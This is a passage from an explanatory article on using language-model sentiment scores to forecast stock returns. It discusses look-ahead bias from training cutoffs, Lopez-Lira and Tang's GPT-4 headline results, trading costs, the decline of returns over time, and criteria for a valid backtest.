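The premium is β₂ multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between the scores. It shows that the 2024 model's score adds information to the earlier model's. But a second model's score usually adds something even when both models have the same information, so some of the 26.4 points may not come from information about the future. Comparing two models trained separately to the same cutoff would show how much. The simple gap between the biased and fair versions is 4.7 points.

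These results look milder than Sarkar and Vafa's, probably because the questions differ. A model can easily learn that there was a pandemic in 2020, since countless articles mention it. Few articles record how a company's shares moved the day after a particular headline, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters can memorise only a little. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), who built the PIT family, likewise report in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* that portfolios based on their models perform similarly to those from models with no date limit. The bias could be much larger for a frontier model, or for forecasts a year ahead. In *Predictive Power of LLMs in Financial Markets*, Shi and Hollifield (2024) used the Federal Reserve's reports on regional economies to predict how assets move together. They concluded that GPT-3.5 had too much look-ahead bias and that older models such as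 BERT did better.

Two recent methods are meant to handle the bias without training new models. In a paper listed for ABFER's *Annual Conference* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan estimate how likely a model is to have trained on each prompt. If its forecasts are more accurate on prompts it has probably trained on, the backtest is biased. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) prompts the model to recall past outcomes, then subtracts the effect of that recall from the scores it gives to possible answers.

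### Do sentiment scores predict returns?

Lopez-Lira and Tang used a version of GPT-4 whose training text ended in September 2021, and gave it only headlines from October 2021 to May 2024. The sample had 159,137 observations on 4,123 American companies. The model classified each headline as good, bad or uncertain for the company's short-term share price.

"Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?" reports that a portfolio based on GPT-4's predictions would have gained from the market's first reaction to news on about 90% of days. This is not the share of headlines GPT-4 judged correctly, and nobody could have earned the return. For overnight news, the first reaction happens between one day's close and the next day's opening, before an ordinary investor can trade. An investor who bought at the opening and sold at the close would have gained on 58% of days.

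This second strategy earned 34 basis points a day before costs, 8 from buying and 26 from selling short. The Sharpe ratios increased with the general ability of the model:

| Model | Sharpe ratio after the opening |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 |
| DistilBART-MNLI, a small general model | 1.26 |
| Most basic models | Below zero |

The study tested twelve models, including FinBERT, and general models with no special training in finance did best. In the September 2023 version of the paper, Lopez-Lira and Tang wrote that BERT could not forecast returns accurately. The comparison does not isolate the value of financial text, because GPT-4 is far larger than FinBERT and can be given an instruction naming the company. That ability matters for headlines like "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". A data vendor's program scored it as positive for Humana, while GPT-4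 rated it negative because Humana's shareholders would not get the price a buyer would have paid.

Other evidence also seems to show that better reading of sentiment gives better forecasts. *Sentiment trading with large language models* (2024) reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.05 for scores from OPT and 1.23 for a word-list method. DatedGPT's fair ratio of 3.20 covers eleven years, and the model's design rules out look-ahead bias. But in a much smaller sample of earnings releases, Bisharat and Hean found no link between any method's scores and the next day's share price.

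### What trading costs leave

The strategy opens and closes all its positions every day, so it pays for four trades a day, one to open and one to close on each of the buying and short sides. The 34 basis points disappear once each trade costs 34 ÷ 4 = 8.5 basis points. For the buying side alone, the limit is 4 basis points. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that prices kept moving longest for small companies and after bad news, where trading and short selling tend to be expensive. They conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

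i3 Invest's interview *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* reports that the result held up even with trading costs of 25 basis points. That fits the newer figures only if the 25 points cover a whole day's trading, which would leave a return of 9 points a day. If they applied to each trade, the strategy would lose 66 points a day. Lopez-Lira said in the same interview that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working.

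The yearly results point the same way:

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The standard errors use the rule of thumb 1 ÷ √(years of data). The decline is steady, but the last figure is within one standard error of zero. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices adjusted sooner because more investors were using such models, and they call the evidence for this suggestive. A few training documents from after the official cutoff could also make the earliest months look best. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked for this and found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was larger later in the period, the opposite of what such a leak would produce.

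### What a valid test needs

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* describes the choice of test dates as a trap, because a long backtest is misleading and the period after a model's cutoff is too short for reliable conclusions. As a rule of thumb, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of data before its result is two standard errors above zero, and developers will have replaced most models by then. Date-limited models avoid the problem but are much smaller than current general models.

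A sound test of forecasts from text meets these conditions:

- Every forecast concerns a date after the last text used in any stage of training, including instruction training.
- Nobody chose the training text with hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa point out that a collection limited to companies that survived leaks information even if every article in it is old.
- The inputs are the documents as first published, without later restatements.
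- Trades happen at prices available after the news appeared, and the results deduct trading and borrowing costs.
- The researchers fix the prompt and the trading rule before they see the test results.

Sarkar and Vafa recommend that researchers who use earlier dates report results from inside and outside the training period separately. A gap between the two does not prove bias, because some years are easier to predict than others.

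Continued pretraining usually moves a model's cutoff, so a test comparing a finance model with its base model has to start after the later of the two cutoffs. FinPythia was trained on financial news up to 2022, later than anything in Pythia's original training data. In a backtest on 2021, FinPythia could beat Pythia just because its training data covered that year, and the result would look like a benefit of financial training. A test of this pair has to start in 2023.
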